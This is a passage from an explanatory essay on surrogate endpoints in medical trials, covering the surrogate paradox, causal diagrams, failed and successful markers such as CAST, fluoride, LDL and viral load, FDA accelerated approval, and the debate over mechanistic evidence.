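An AI indicator can go through these checks if its target event has happened often enough, and researchers applied trial-level surrogacy to AI evaluations in 2026. If the event has never happened, a developer can show that a safety measure improves the indicator, which corresponds to criterion 1, but can't check the other three criteria without outcome data. Prentice thought that even with good outcome data, researchers would usually also need a biological argument to claim that a marker met his criteria.

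## How can the marker improve while the patient gets worse?

Prentice's criteria can show that a marker has failed, but not why. To explain a failure, researchers usually draw a diagram with arrows from the disease to the marker, from the marker to the outcome, and from the treatment to whatever it affects. They then check whether any of the arrows represents an effect that doesn't exist, or whether they left one out.

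### The causal diagrams

In the best case for a surrogate, as Fleming and DeMets drew it, the disease harms the patient only through the marker, and the treatment helps only through the marker. They also drew four cases in which this does not hold.

The marker may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. If the disease affects both, they are correlated, but changing the marker does nothing for the patient. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) summarises a talk in which Fleming gave an example. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Interleukin-2 raises a mother's CD4 count but has no effect on transmission.

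The disease may also cause the outcome through several pathways, and the treatment may block only the one that involves the marker. If that pathway accounts for a quarter of deaths, a drug that returns every patient's marker to normal can prevent at most a quarter of them.

Sometimes a treatment works through a mechanism that doesn't affect the marker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have weak immune systems and get serious infections. Researchers considered testing gamma-interferon by whether it helped the children's bodies kill bacteria, which would have spared half of them three placebo injections a week, but decided to count infections instead. According to Fleming, the drug reduced serious infections by 70% and had no effect on the marker, so a trial that relied on the marker would have rejected an effective treatment.

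Only the fourth diagram, as drawn, shows how a treatment could make patients worse, because in it the treatment also affects the outcome through mechanisms outside the disease process. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and early cholesterol drugs, which lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as intended, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%.

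Encainide and flecainide fit the fourth diagram because they made fatal arrhythmias more likely, an effect that did not show up in the count of extra beats. Torcetrapib fits it too, because it raised aldosterone. But torcetrapib also fits the diagram in which the marker is not on the causal path, because HDL cholesterol seems to do little to protect the arteries.

Fleming uses torcetrapib to illustrate what he calls bridging. Torcetrapib works differently from statins, but because statins had improved blood fats and prevented heart attacks, it was tempting to judge torcetrapib by blood fats too. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming warn in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that a surrogate that is valid for one drug may not be valid even for another drug of the same class.

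Drawing these diagrams is much easier than knowing which one is true. Fleming and DeMets admit they could only speculate about why particular surrogates had failed, and they thought more than one diagram might apply to the antiarrhythmic drugs. A diagram also contains only the arrows somebody has thought of. Before CAST, many cardiologists would probably have drawn something close to the ideal chain.

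### The surrogate paradox

In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the name *surrogate paradox* to cases where a treatment improves the marker and improving the marker improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. So knowing the direction of both links does not tell us the direction of the overall effect. Chen and colleagues showed that this can happen even with markers that meet the statistical criterion for a surrogate or count as principal surrogates.

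Later papers often use a looser definition, in which a better marker value only has to be associated with a better outcome. This definition is closer to what doctors know in practice, since any risk marker meets it.

Fleming describes a trial in patients with end-stage kidney disease that compared a standard and a high dose of epoetin, a drug that raises haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Within the dose groups, each 10-point rise in haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so one would have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher. Fleming attributes the extra deaths to drug effects that haematocrit does not capture, probably including blood clots.

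VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, gives three possible reasons why a marker can improve while the patient gets worse. The treatment may affect the outcome directly, without acting through the marker. Something else may affect both the marker and the outcome. Or the treatment may change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

### A direct effect

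In an invented example, 3.5% of patients die on placebo. A drug suppresses the marker, which cuts the risk of death by 1.0 percentage point, but the drug's toxicity adds 5.8 points. The risk on the drug is then 8.3%, which is 4.8 points higher than on placebo.

The net rise matches the one in CAST, but the division into benefit and toxicity is invented, because a trial measures only the net effect. A benefit of 3.0 points with toxicity of 7.8 would produce the same death rates, and so would no benefit with toxicity of 4.8. Even if suppressing extra beats had saved everyone who would otherwise have died, toxicity of 8.3 points would explain the result. We therefore cannot determine from CAST whether suppressing the beats did any good.

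The same problem affects trials with good results. Fleming imagines a diabetes drug that prevents exactly as many heart attacks, strokes and deaths as its effect on blood sugar would predict. The drug could still have an unknown benefit and an unknown harm that cancel out, so this result would not prove that it works through blood sugar alone. Another drug might have the same harm without the benefit.

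### A common cause

If a common cause accounts for the whole association between marker and outcome, changing the marker has no effect on the outcome. A common cause can also hide a marker's harm. In another invented example, half the patients are robust, with a marker of 60 and a 2% risk of death, and half are frail, with a marker of 40 and a 10% risk. Each extra point on the marker adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's risk, but a high marker looks protective because the robust patients are so much healthier.

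A drug that raises everyone's marker by 10 points and does nothing else will then increase the risk to 3% in robust patients and 11% in frail ones. People with high markers still die less often than people with low ones, with or without the drug.

A common cause may also have contributed to the misleading association between haematocrit and survival in the epoetin trial. Healthier patients may have responded better to the drug, in which case a high haematocrit would predict survival even if raising it did no good.

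### Different people

The paradox can occur even when a better marker benefits everyone and the drug acts only through the marker. In another example with invented numbers, a low marker is healthy and patients fall into two equal groups.

| | Change in marker | Risk per marker point (percentage points) | Change in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the patients | −10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
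| The other half | +4 | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| Average | −3 | 0.55 | +1.5 |

The drug greatly lowers the marker in the half of patients whose risk hardly depends on it, and slightly raises it in the half whose risk depends on it heavily. If both halves start with the same range of marker values, a population study would find that risk rises by an average of 0.55 percentage points for each point on the marker. Researchers who saw the average marker fall by 3 points would predict that risk would fall by 1.65 percentage points, but it would rise by 1.5.

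### Which conditions rule the paradox out?

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes an informal check that VanderWeele proposed. Researchers ask whether each of the three sources might be present, and if all three seem unlikely, they can have more confidence in the surrogate. The check relies on judgement, and cardiologists in the 1980s might well have judged all three unlikely.

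There are also formal conditions. Let S be the marker and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both, and let the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for treatment and placebo. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

1. In each treatment group, P(Y > y | S = s) does not fall as s rises. Patients with better markers do at least as well as those with worse ones.
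2. P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s. Whatever level we choose, at least as many patients exceed it on the treatment as on placebo.
3. P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s and y. Among patients with the same marker value, those on the treatment do at least as well.

To see why these conditions are enough, we can imagine turning the placebo group into the treated group in two steps. First, we give the placebo group the treated group's mix of marker values but keep the placebo outcomes at each value. The new mix is at least as good, and better marker values go with outcomes at least as good, so the group does no worse. Then we replace the outcomes at each marker value with those of treated patients. By the third condition, the group again does no worse, and it now matches the treated group.

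The toxic drug violates the third condition, because patients who take it die more often than placebo patients with the same marker value. In the example with two halves, the second condition fails. The average marker improves, but if marker values start out normally distributed, the most dangerous readings become more common on the drug. Researchers could detect this without outcome data by comparing the full distribution of readings and not just the averages.

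Researchers can test all three conditions in a randomised trial that records both the marker and the outcome, without identifying every common cause of the two. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers other conditions that can also be tested using only observed data. But a new trial that measures only the marker can test only the second condition, and an unknown toxic effect could violate the third.

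*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) argues that even if all such conditions hold in an earlier trial, they protect patients in the next one only if the relationship between marker and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a violation does not prove that the treatment is harmful.

A good average result also doesn't show that nobody was harmed. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even when it worsens nobody's marker and a better marker is never bad for anyone. If researchers can rule out such harm, they have also ruled out the paradox in the averages.

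### How different would the next trial have to be?

Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much the relationship between marker and outcome would have to change before an apparent benefit became a harm. They use an earlier trial that measured both to estimate the average outcome at each marker value in each treatment group. They then generate many relationships that differ from these estimates by a limited amount, and apply each to the marker values from the new trial. This gives a range of possible effects on the outcome.

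They call the share of these effects that are harmful the *resilience probability*, so a high value is a bad sign, despite the name. A second measure, the *resilience bound*, is a pessimistic estimate of the treatment's effect. If it is negative, the paradox is possible. The *resilience set* contains the relationships for which this bound stays above a chosen threshold.

Such an analysis could be applied to the toxic drug. Suppose an earlier, harmless drug had suppressed the marker equally well and cut the risk of death by 1.0 percentage point. If the new drug raised the risk by more than 1.0 point at every marker value, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. An increase just above 1.0 point would be a small departure from the earlier trial, so a cautious analyst would conclude that the marker could not guarantee a benefit.

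But researchers have to decide how large a departure to allow, and Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that this is the difficult part. The new trial has no outcomes on which to base the decision. A researcher convinced that antiarrhythmic drugs were safe would have allowed only small departures and might have been reassured by the result. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) uses several earlier studies to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new one. Seeing how much the relationship has varied so far makes the choice less arbitrary, but a new kind of drug may depart from it further than any earlier one did.

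### Planning for the worst case

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address a different uncertainty. A trial shows how the marker and the outcome are distributed in each group, but not whether the people whose markers improve are the same people who benefit. To measure how useful the marker is for predicting individual benefit, they define

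R = E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − βΔ_S)²]

Here Δ_Y is the treatment's effect on one person's outcome, Δ_S is its effect on that person's marker, E is the average over everyone, and β is the weight researchers give the marker. If they ignore the marker, β and R are both zero. If R is negative, using the marker is worse than ignoring it.

Because nobody takes both the treatment and the placebo, many combinations of Δ_Y and Δ_S are compatible with the same trial. The framework sets β to give the best worst-case result across the combinations that the researchers allow. When the data cannot rule out that the marker and the outcome tend to move in opposite directions, β shrinks towards zero, which amounts to advice not to use the marker.

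Liu and colleagues tested this on kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. They estimated the relationship between the two changes separately in each of three trials, and used each estimate to predict the result of a fourth. The surrogate scored 0.60, 0.28 and 0.00 for the three trials, where zero means no demonstrable value. These scores are so imprecise that chance could explain the differences between them.

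Using the trial that scored zero, the framework predicted no effect in the fourth trial, while a conventional method predicted 3.9, a large overestimate. Using the trial with the highest score, the conventional method predicted 1.5, which was slightly more accurate than the framework's more cautious 1.2.

Liu and colleagues point out that the framework does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox, although they give extra conditions that do. The framework also assumes that patients with the same initial characteristics would respond the same way in both trials. This is a strong assumption even in their own example, where one of the earlier trials tested the drug dapagliflozin and the fourth tested a very-low-protein diet. A new drug with an unknown toxic effect would violate the assumption, so no one could have used the framework to foresee a result like CAST's.

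### Goodhart's law

A related problem in economics is *Goodhart's law*, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The surrogate paradox is closest to the causal version, in which acting on a proxy changes its relationship with the goal. For example, a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything makes the grades useless as a measure of learning. Likewise, once smokers scrub the stains off their fingers, clean fingers no longer indicate a lower risk of cancer.

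Manheim and Garrabrant argue that such effects matter more when people or machines put more effort into improving the proxy, and that this makes the effects especially important for AI.

In the surrogate paradox, the marker can still predict survival even among patients who take a toxic drug. This differs from Goodhart's law, which describes a predictive relationship that breaks down.

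## How often do plausible markers fail, and when have they been right?

Extra heartbeats and HDL cholesterol are famous because they misled so many doctors, so they are weak evidence of how often plausible markers fail. Other markers have failed in other ways, and a few have worked very well. Researchers have tried to count successes and failures, mostly among cancer drugs.

### Four other failures

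Milrinone makes the heart contract more strongly, which seems to be what a patient with heart failure needs. In *Survival of patients with severe congestive heart failure treated with oral milrinone*, Baim, Colucci and colleagues report giving it to 100 patients. After a month, about half of those examined had improved by at least one class on the standard scale of symptoms. But 39% of patients died within six months, and without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had contributed.

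The PROMISE trial (Packer, Carver and colleagues, 1991) randomly assigned 1,088 patients with severe heart failure to placebo or milrinone, a drug that improved the heart's pumping. Over a median of about six months, 168 of the 561 patients on milrinone died (30%), compared with 127 of the 527 on placebo (24%). The relative risk was 1.28, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61. The investigators did not know how milrinone had increased deaths.

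Researchers understand better why fluoride failed as a treatment for osteoporosis, which leaves bones thin and easily broken. Fluoride makes bones denser, but it also changes the chemistry of bone mineral, so the new bone is more brittle. Bone density doesn't show this because, like HDL cholesterol, it measures quantity rather than quality. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35%. The women on fluoride had 163 new spine fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that chance could explain. The fluoride group also had three times as many fractures elsewhere, 72 compared with 24. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine*, a review of several trials, reaches a similar conclusion.

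People with chronic kidney disease are more likely to die if they have low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). The TREAT trial, published in 2009, tested whether raising haemoglobin would help 4,038 patients who also had diabetes. Half took darbepoetin, a drug similar to the epoetin in Fleming's example. Their haemoglobin rose to a median of 12.5 grams per decilitre, compared with 10.6 on placebo. Similar proportions of the two groups died or had a major cardiovascular event (31.4% on darbepoetin, 29.7% on placebo), but 5.0% of patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 2.6% on placebo.

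Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. In a trial of 722 women with advanced breast cancer, adding it to chemotherapy doubled median *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. The FDA approved this use in 2008. Two more trials found smaller gains in progression-free survival, and median overall survival across the three trials was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 without it. The FDA revoked the approval in 2011. The marker failed here mainly because the drug brought little or no gain in overall survival, although it also had serious side effects.

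### Markers that have worked

In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients with advanced HIV infection, adding the drug indinavir to two older drugs lowered *viral load*, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, much more than the older drugs did alone. It also cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died in less than a year from 11% to 6%.

The CD4 count, which had seemed just as plausible a marker, failed in the Concorde trial (1994). People who started the drug zidovudine early kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of the others. Viral load was also imperfect. A pooled analysis of 16 early trials, published in 2000, found that similar differences in viral load did not always go with similar differences in AIDS and death. Those trials all tested one class of rather weak drugs. Later combinations of drugs from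 several classes keep the virus suppressed for years, and people who take them rarely develop AIDS.

A 2010 analysis of 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants found that each 39 mg/dL reduction in LDL cholesterol prevented about 22% of heart attacks, strokes and other major vascular events. We can use this to predict a trial's result, as we did for the HDL drugs. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994), simvastatin lowered LDL by about 68 mg/dL, so the predicted relative risk was 0.78 raised to the power 68/39, or 0.65. The observed relative risk of heart attacks and coronary deaths was 0.66. This check is not independent, because the trial is one of the 26, but no HDL drug's result was anywhere near its prediction.

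Other ways of lowering LDL work about as well as statins. A 2016 analysis of 49 trials found a relative risk of 0.77 for each 39 mg/dL reduction in LDL from statins. For the same reduction from diet, bowel surgery and other drugs that help the liver remove LDL from the blood, it was 0.75.

In 2016, Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials of blood pressure reduction with more than 600,000 participants. Each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure was associated with 27% fewer strokes and 13% fewer deaths from all causes. This is stronger evidence about survival than Lassere and colleagues had from their smaller set of trials, but an average reduction in deaths does not show that blood pressure can predict the effect of a new drug.

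Viral load, LDL and blood pressure have each been tested in many outcome trials of drugs that work in different ways, and larger improvements in the marker usually go with larger benefits. This evidence distinguishes them from the markers that failed, which also had good mechanisms. Even these markers are unreliable for some drugs. Torcetrapib lowered LDL but increased deaths. In ALLHAT, a large trial of blood-pressure drugs, patients on doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on a diuretic, although the groups' average systolic pressures differed by only 2 or 3 mm Hg.

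Bone density has both failed and succeeded as a marker for fractures. After the fluoride trial, companies had to show that new osteoporosis drugs prevented fractures. In 2013 a group of academics began collecting records from 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants, mostly of drugs that act on the cells that break down or build bone. Across those trials, treatments that raised density more also prevented more fractures. For both spine fractures and fractures elsewhere, at least one measure of density had a trial-level R² above 0.65. On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials.

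The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has published a history of the project, calls fluoride a mechanistic exception and says the animal tests now required would have stopped it before it reached patients. That is plausible, but researchers worked out what made fluoride exceptional only after it had failed.

### How the FDA grades surrogates

The FDA's glossary places *candidate* surrogates, which researchers are still evaluating, below "reasonably likely" and "validated" ones. A company can study a candidate surrogate but cannot get approval based on it alone. A validated surrogate can support regular approval, just as a clinical outcome can.

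In 1992, during the HIV epidemic, the FDA introduced *accelerated approval*, which is based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company can sell the drug while it runs the required confirmatory trial. If the trial confirms a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval. A 2022 law also lets the FDA require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug.

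The follow-up is weaker in practice. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that nearly half of the uses granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. For more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory evidence also relied on a surrogate.

The FDA's reasons for trusting a particular surrogate are also hard to find. Since 2018 the agency has published a table of surrogates it has accepted or would accept, which now has more than 200 entries. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the table gives no evidence for any of them, although companies treat it as a list of approved measures.

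The most disputed decision was the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The agency approved it because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, even though the agency's own statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and changes in patients' condition. Three outside advisers resigned, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. Amyloid may still be of some use as a marker. In a 2022 trial of 1,795 patients, a similar drug, lecanemab, cleared amyloid and slowed decline, though only by about half a point on an 18-point scale over 18 months.

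### What the reviews found

*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 36 articles with 65 trial-level correlations between treatments' effects on a cancer surrogate and their effects on survival. It classed 34 correlations as low (r of 0.7 or less, equivalent to an R² of 0.49 or less), 16 as medium, and 15 as high (r of at least 0.85, equivalent to an R² of at least 0.72).

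All 36 articles left out some relevant trials. Only five tried to include unpublished trials, and even those five used only 352 of the 684 eligible trials. Prasad and his colleagues acknowledged that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, according to Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015).

A surrogate that is reliable in one cancer can be unreliable in another. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) notes that progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. A doctor who relied on it to judge bevacizumab in breast cancer because it had worked in other cancers would have gone beyond the evidence.

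*Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* (Kim and Prasad, 2016) examined 55 cancer approvals that relied on surrogates and, for 25 of them, found no formal analysis of whether the surrogate predicted survival. Eleven of those 25 were regular approvals, which are supposed to rest on better evidence than accelerated ones.

Joshua Wallach led a similar review for chronic diseases other than cancer, *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). The researchers took 37 markers from the FDA's table and searched for pooled analyses of clinical trials that compared a treatment's effect on the marker with its effect on any clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the markers. For the other 15, they found 54 analyses covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. Only 59 of the pairs had a published r or R², and 10 of those reached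 the high standard (r of at least 0.85) in at least one analysis. The Institute for Progress counts three of the 37 markers as having consistently strong evidence.

That standard is demanding, however. The Institute for Progress gives an R² of 0.58 for diastolic blood pressure (the lower number in a reading) as a surrogate for stroke. That would count as only medium strength, as would bone density at 0.65. A marker can fall short of "high" and still be among the best in medicine.

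Other researchers have followed individual drugs to see whether they helped patients. Kim and Prasad (2015) found 36 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved from 2008 to 2012 on the basis of a surrogate. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival Benefit* reports that after a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown that five of them lengthened life. Trials of another 18 had failed to show this, and the effect of the remaining 13 on survival was still unknown.

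An FDA spokeswoman told RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, that survival is not the only benefit that matters. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) counts improvements in quality of life as well. Of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life, 19 had shown neither, and seven were still waiting for results. But the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. Among all 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, only 19 relied on longer survival, and one followed a negative trial.

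Naci and colleagues looked only at survival and included more drugs and later results. They examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By late 2024, 27 had been shown to lengthen life, 30 had not, and the effect of the other 33 on survival was still unknown.

| Review | What it counted | Good result | No good result | Unknown | Possible share with a good result |
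|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Prasad (2015) | 36 cancer drugs, by survival | 5 | 18 | 13 | 14–50% |
| Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff | 46 uses of cancer drugs, by survival or quality of life | 20 | 19 | 7 | 43–59% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 uses of cancer drugs, by survival | 27 | 30 | 33 | 30–67% |
| Wallach and colleagues | 37 markers for chronic diseases, by consistently strong evidence | 3 | 12 | 22 | 8–68% |

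The last column shows the lowest and highest possible shares of successes, which assume that none or all of the unknown cases turn out well. The highest shares are probably too high for the cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to regular approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to be confirmed soonest. If so, the drugs still awaiting a decision include a smaller share of successes than those already decided.

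A drug that showed no survival benefit in a trial may still have had one. Many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes a difference in survival harder to detect.

### What these rates leave out

We can't tell from these reviews how often a marker with a plausible mechanism fails, because nobody has a list of all such markers. Researchers can evaluate a surrogate only with data from outcome trials, and they run those trials for popular markers and promising drugs. Markers without such trials could succeed more or less often than those with them. Wallach's 22 markers without a pooled analysis therefore can't be counted as either failures or successes.

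Studies of approved drugs leave out two further groups. The first is drugs that improved their marker but then failed and never reached the market, such as torcetrapib and dalcetrapib. The second is drugs that companies dropped because the marker did not improve, including any that would have helped patients anyway, as gamma-interferon did.

A failure rate also counts drugs that do nothing together with drugs that kill people. Naci and colleagues modelled how many years of life patients gained from early access to each drug. Of the 90 uses, 45 lengthened life, 41 made no difference and four shortened it. This suggests that harm like that seen in CAST is much rarer than a lack of benefit. But the researchers assumed no gain when there were no survival data, so some of the 41 may be harmful. They also used the trials' estimates even when these were not statistically significant, so some of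 the four may be due to chance.

The number of untested surrogates could grow quickly, because AI models can now predict disease from cheap measurements. For example, a model can learn to predict heart failure from untreated people's electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and researchers could then compare its predictions before and after a treatment. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, warn that even an accurate model can fail as a surrogate, for the same reasons that any other marker can.

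### Should regulators rely on surrogates more?

The Institute for Progress thinks better surrogates would bring patients more drugs, sooner. A company usually files its patent long before approval, so every year of testing leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. The institute cites a 2015 study of private spending on cancer research. About 92% of blood cancer approvals relied on surrogates, compared with 53% for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more investment. The two groups also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that surrogates caused the difference in investment. The study also estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

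Trials can be much smaller, shorter and cheaper when they measure bone density instead of counting fractures. A fracture trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 patients, takes three to five years or longer, and often costs more than $500 million. The institute estimates that a bone density trial needs 500 to 1,000 patients, takes less than 18 months, and could cost under $100 million.

But its own account of osteoporosis research includes a counterexample, Merck's drug odanacatib, which prevented fractures in a trial of more than 16,000 women. Merck abandoned it because it increased strokes. About 2.3% of women on the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.7% on placebo. In a trial with 500 women in each group, that would be about 12 strokes on the drug and 9 on placebo, even with equally long follow-up. A trial that measured only bone density would almost certainly have found the drug effective and missed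 the harm.

The critics would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a surrogate. Dalia Dawoud and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that trials should use surrogates only as a last resort, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes keeping accelerated approval but having the FDA publish the evidence for each surrogate, review it every year and drop surrogates that fail. It also proposes public funding for this work, because drug companies have little reason to pay for it when a negative result could lose them a product.

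The institute agrees with much of this. It complains that the FDA rarely checks old surrogates but takes years to accept new ones, and it too wants more public investment in testing surrogates. The main disagreement is over what to do while patients are dying and the evidence is incomplete.

The record of accelerated approval is mixed. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 additional years of life between 2012 and 2022 and cost Medicare, the public insurance programme, $20.1 billion. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, account for 68% of those years. Breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million per year of life gained, compared with about $26,000 for melanoma drugs.

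*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is more positive. It found that in ordinary practice, patients on most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. They also did not use randomised comparisons, so, as in the recent studies of flecainide, the drugs may have gone to healthier patients.

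## When is a mechanism enough by itself?

A mechanism alone rarely shows that a treatment works, but sometimes a mechanism and a little clinical evidence are enough. This is most likely when a disease has one known cause and a predictable course, because a recovery after treatment is then hard to explain in any other way. The FDA has proposed approving some drugs for very rare diseases on roughly these grounds. The proposal is relevant to an older argument among philosophers about how much weight to give mechanisms.

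### The philosophical dispute

*Evidence-based medicine* is a movement to base treatment on clinical research, above all randomised trials. Its founders wrote in 1992 that reasoning from how a disease works was not enough to justify a clinical decision. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) points out that a leading scheme for ranking medical evidence, published in 2008, leaves out mechanisms.

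The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both *difference-making* evidence, which shows that outcomes differ with and without the supposed cause, and evidence of a mechanism that could produce the difference. They think a correlation with no plausible mechanism is probably spurious, like the one between the number of storks in an area and its birth rate.

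They also cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the nineteenth century that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from childbed fever. Doctors rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. Howick draws the opposite lesson, that many mothers and babies died because doctors wanted a mechanism when they already had a good comparison. People also took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In his view, a good trial can establish that a treatment works even if nobody knows why.

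Mechanism and difference-making evidence can also agree and both be wrong, as happened with hormone therapy before a randomised trial revealed the harm. One study followed 2,656 women who took oestrogen and 3,437 who did not for at least ten years, and found lower mortality among the users. This fitted what researchers believed about the mechanism, that oestrogen lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely.

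However, women who did not take hormones also had a higher death rate from homicide. No effect on the arteries could explain this, so it was a warning sign that the two groups differed in other ways. Russo and Williamson could reply that they never said two weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong one. Howick concludes that the quality of evidence matters more than having both kinds.

Part of the disagreement is about what mechanistic evidence means. Williamson told Howick that he meant evidence that a mechanism exists, which a trial might supply. Howick means reasoning from a known mechanism to a prediction about patients. *Mechanistic evidence* (Illari, 2011) separates several readings of the Russo-Williamson thesis and defends two of the weaker ones but not the stronger. Anyone who relies on a surrogate endpoint is reasoning in Howick's sense, because the trial that would measure patients'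 outcomes hasn't taken place.

Brendan Clarke, Veli-Pekka Parkkinen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Russo and Williamson, want reviewers to grade evidence of mechanism as carefully as they grade trials. A reviewer would write out the proposed mechanism, judge the evidence for each part, and look for gaps and for other mechanisms that might counteract it. This would be clearly better than calling a theory "plausible", but it has the same limitation as a causal diagram.

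### Whether the links exist, and whether the treatment helps

Someone who calls a mechanism "well established" usually means that each link in the chain exists. Patients need to know whether the treatment does more good than harm through all the paths by which it acts. If effects simply add up, the treatment's effect on the outcome is

net effect = (a × b × c) + d

where a, b and c are the strengths of three links in the known chain, and d is the combined effect of every other path. Studies of the chain can measure a, b and c very precisely without revealing anything about d. If d is harmful and larger than the product of the other three, the treatment makes patients worse.

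Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers are 90% sure of each of the three links in a chain. If their doubts about the links are independent, they should be about 73% sure of the whole chain. If there is also a 30% chance that other paths do enough harm to outweigh the benefit, the chance that the chain holds and the treatment helps overall is about 51%. Better experiments might make the researchers 99% sure of each link, which would raise the figure to 68%. Even certainty about every link would raise it only to 70%.

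Howick gives several reasons why the other paths are hard to rule out. Anything a patient swallows passes through the body's metabolism, which biochemists have only partly mapped, so nobody can be sure what a drug or its breakdown products will affect. Some drugs also have opposite effects in different patients, and he cites a list of 67 that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Unexpected effects can also be useful. Researchers first tested sildenafil for high blood pressure, but the manufacturer ended up selling it as Viagra.

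### When Howick would accept a mechanism

Howick would still accept reasoning from a mechanism on two conditions. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and must know how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. Second, they must allow for the mechanisms being complex and working only with some probability.

Howick's example is a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a wider airway lets more air through, so radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. Researchers tested this in a trial and found that it did. Howick wonders whether the trial was ethical, given how strong the reasoning already was.

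The goitre argument is convincing, but it depends heavily on clinical studies showing that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Only the last link, from a wider airway to easier breathing, rested on mechanism alone, and that link is mostly a matter of air flowing through a tube. Clinical evidence had already dealt with most of d.

Howick's first condition is also hard to apply, because an account of a mechanism can look complete when it leaves out a path. Many cardiologists in 1987 would have said they understood how extra heartbeats led to sudden death, and some thought a placebo trial unethical for much the same reason that Howick questions the goitre trial. The goitre case differs because patients had already taken the treatment in studies that would have revealed common serious harms.

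### The FDA's plausible mechanism pathway

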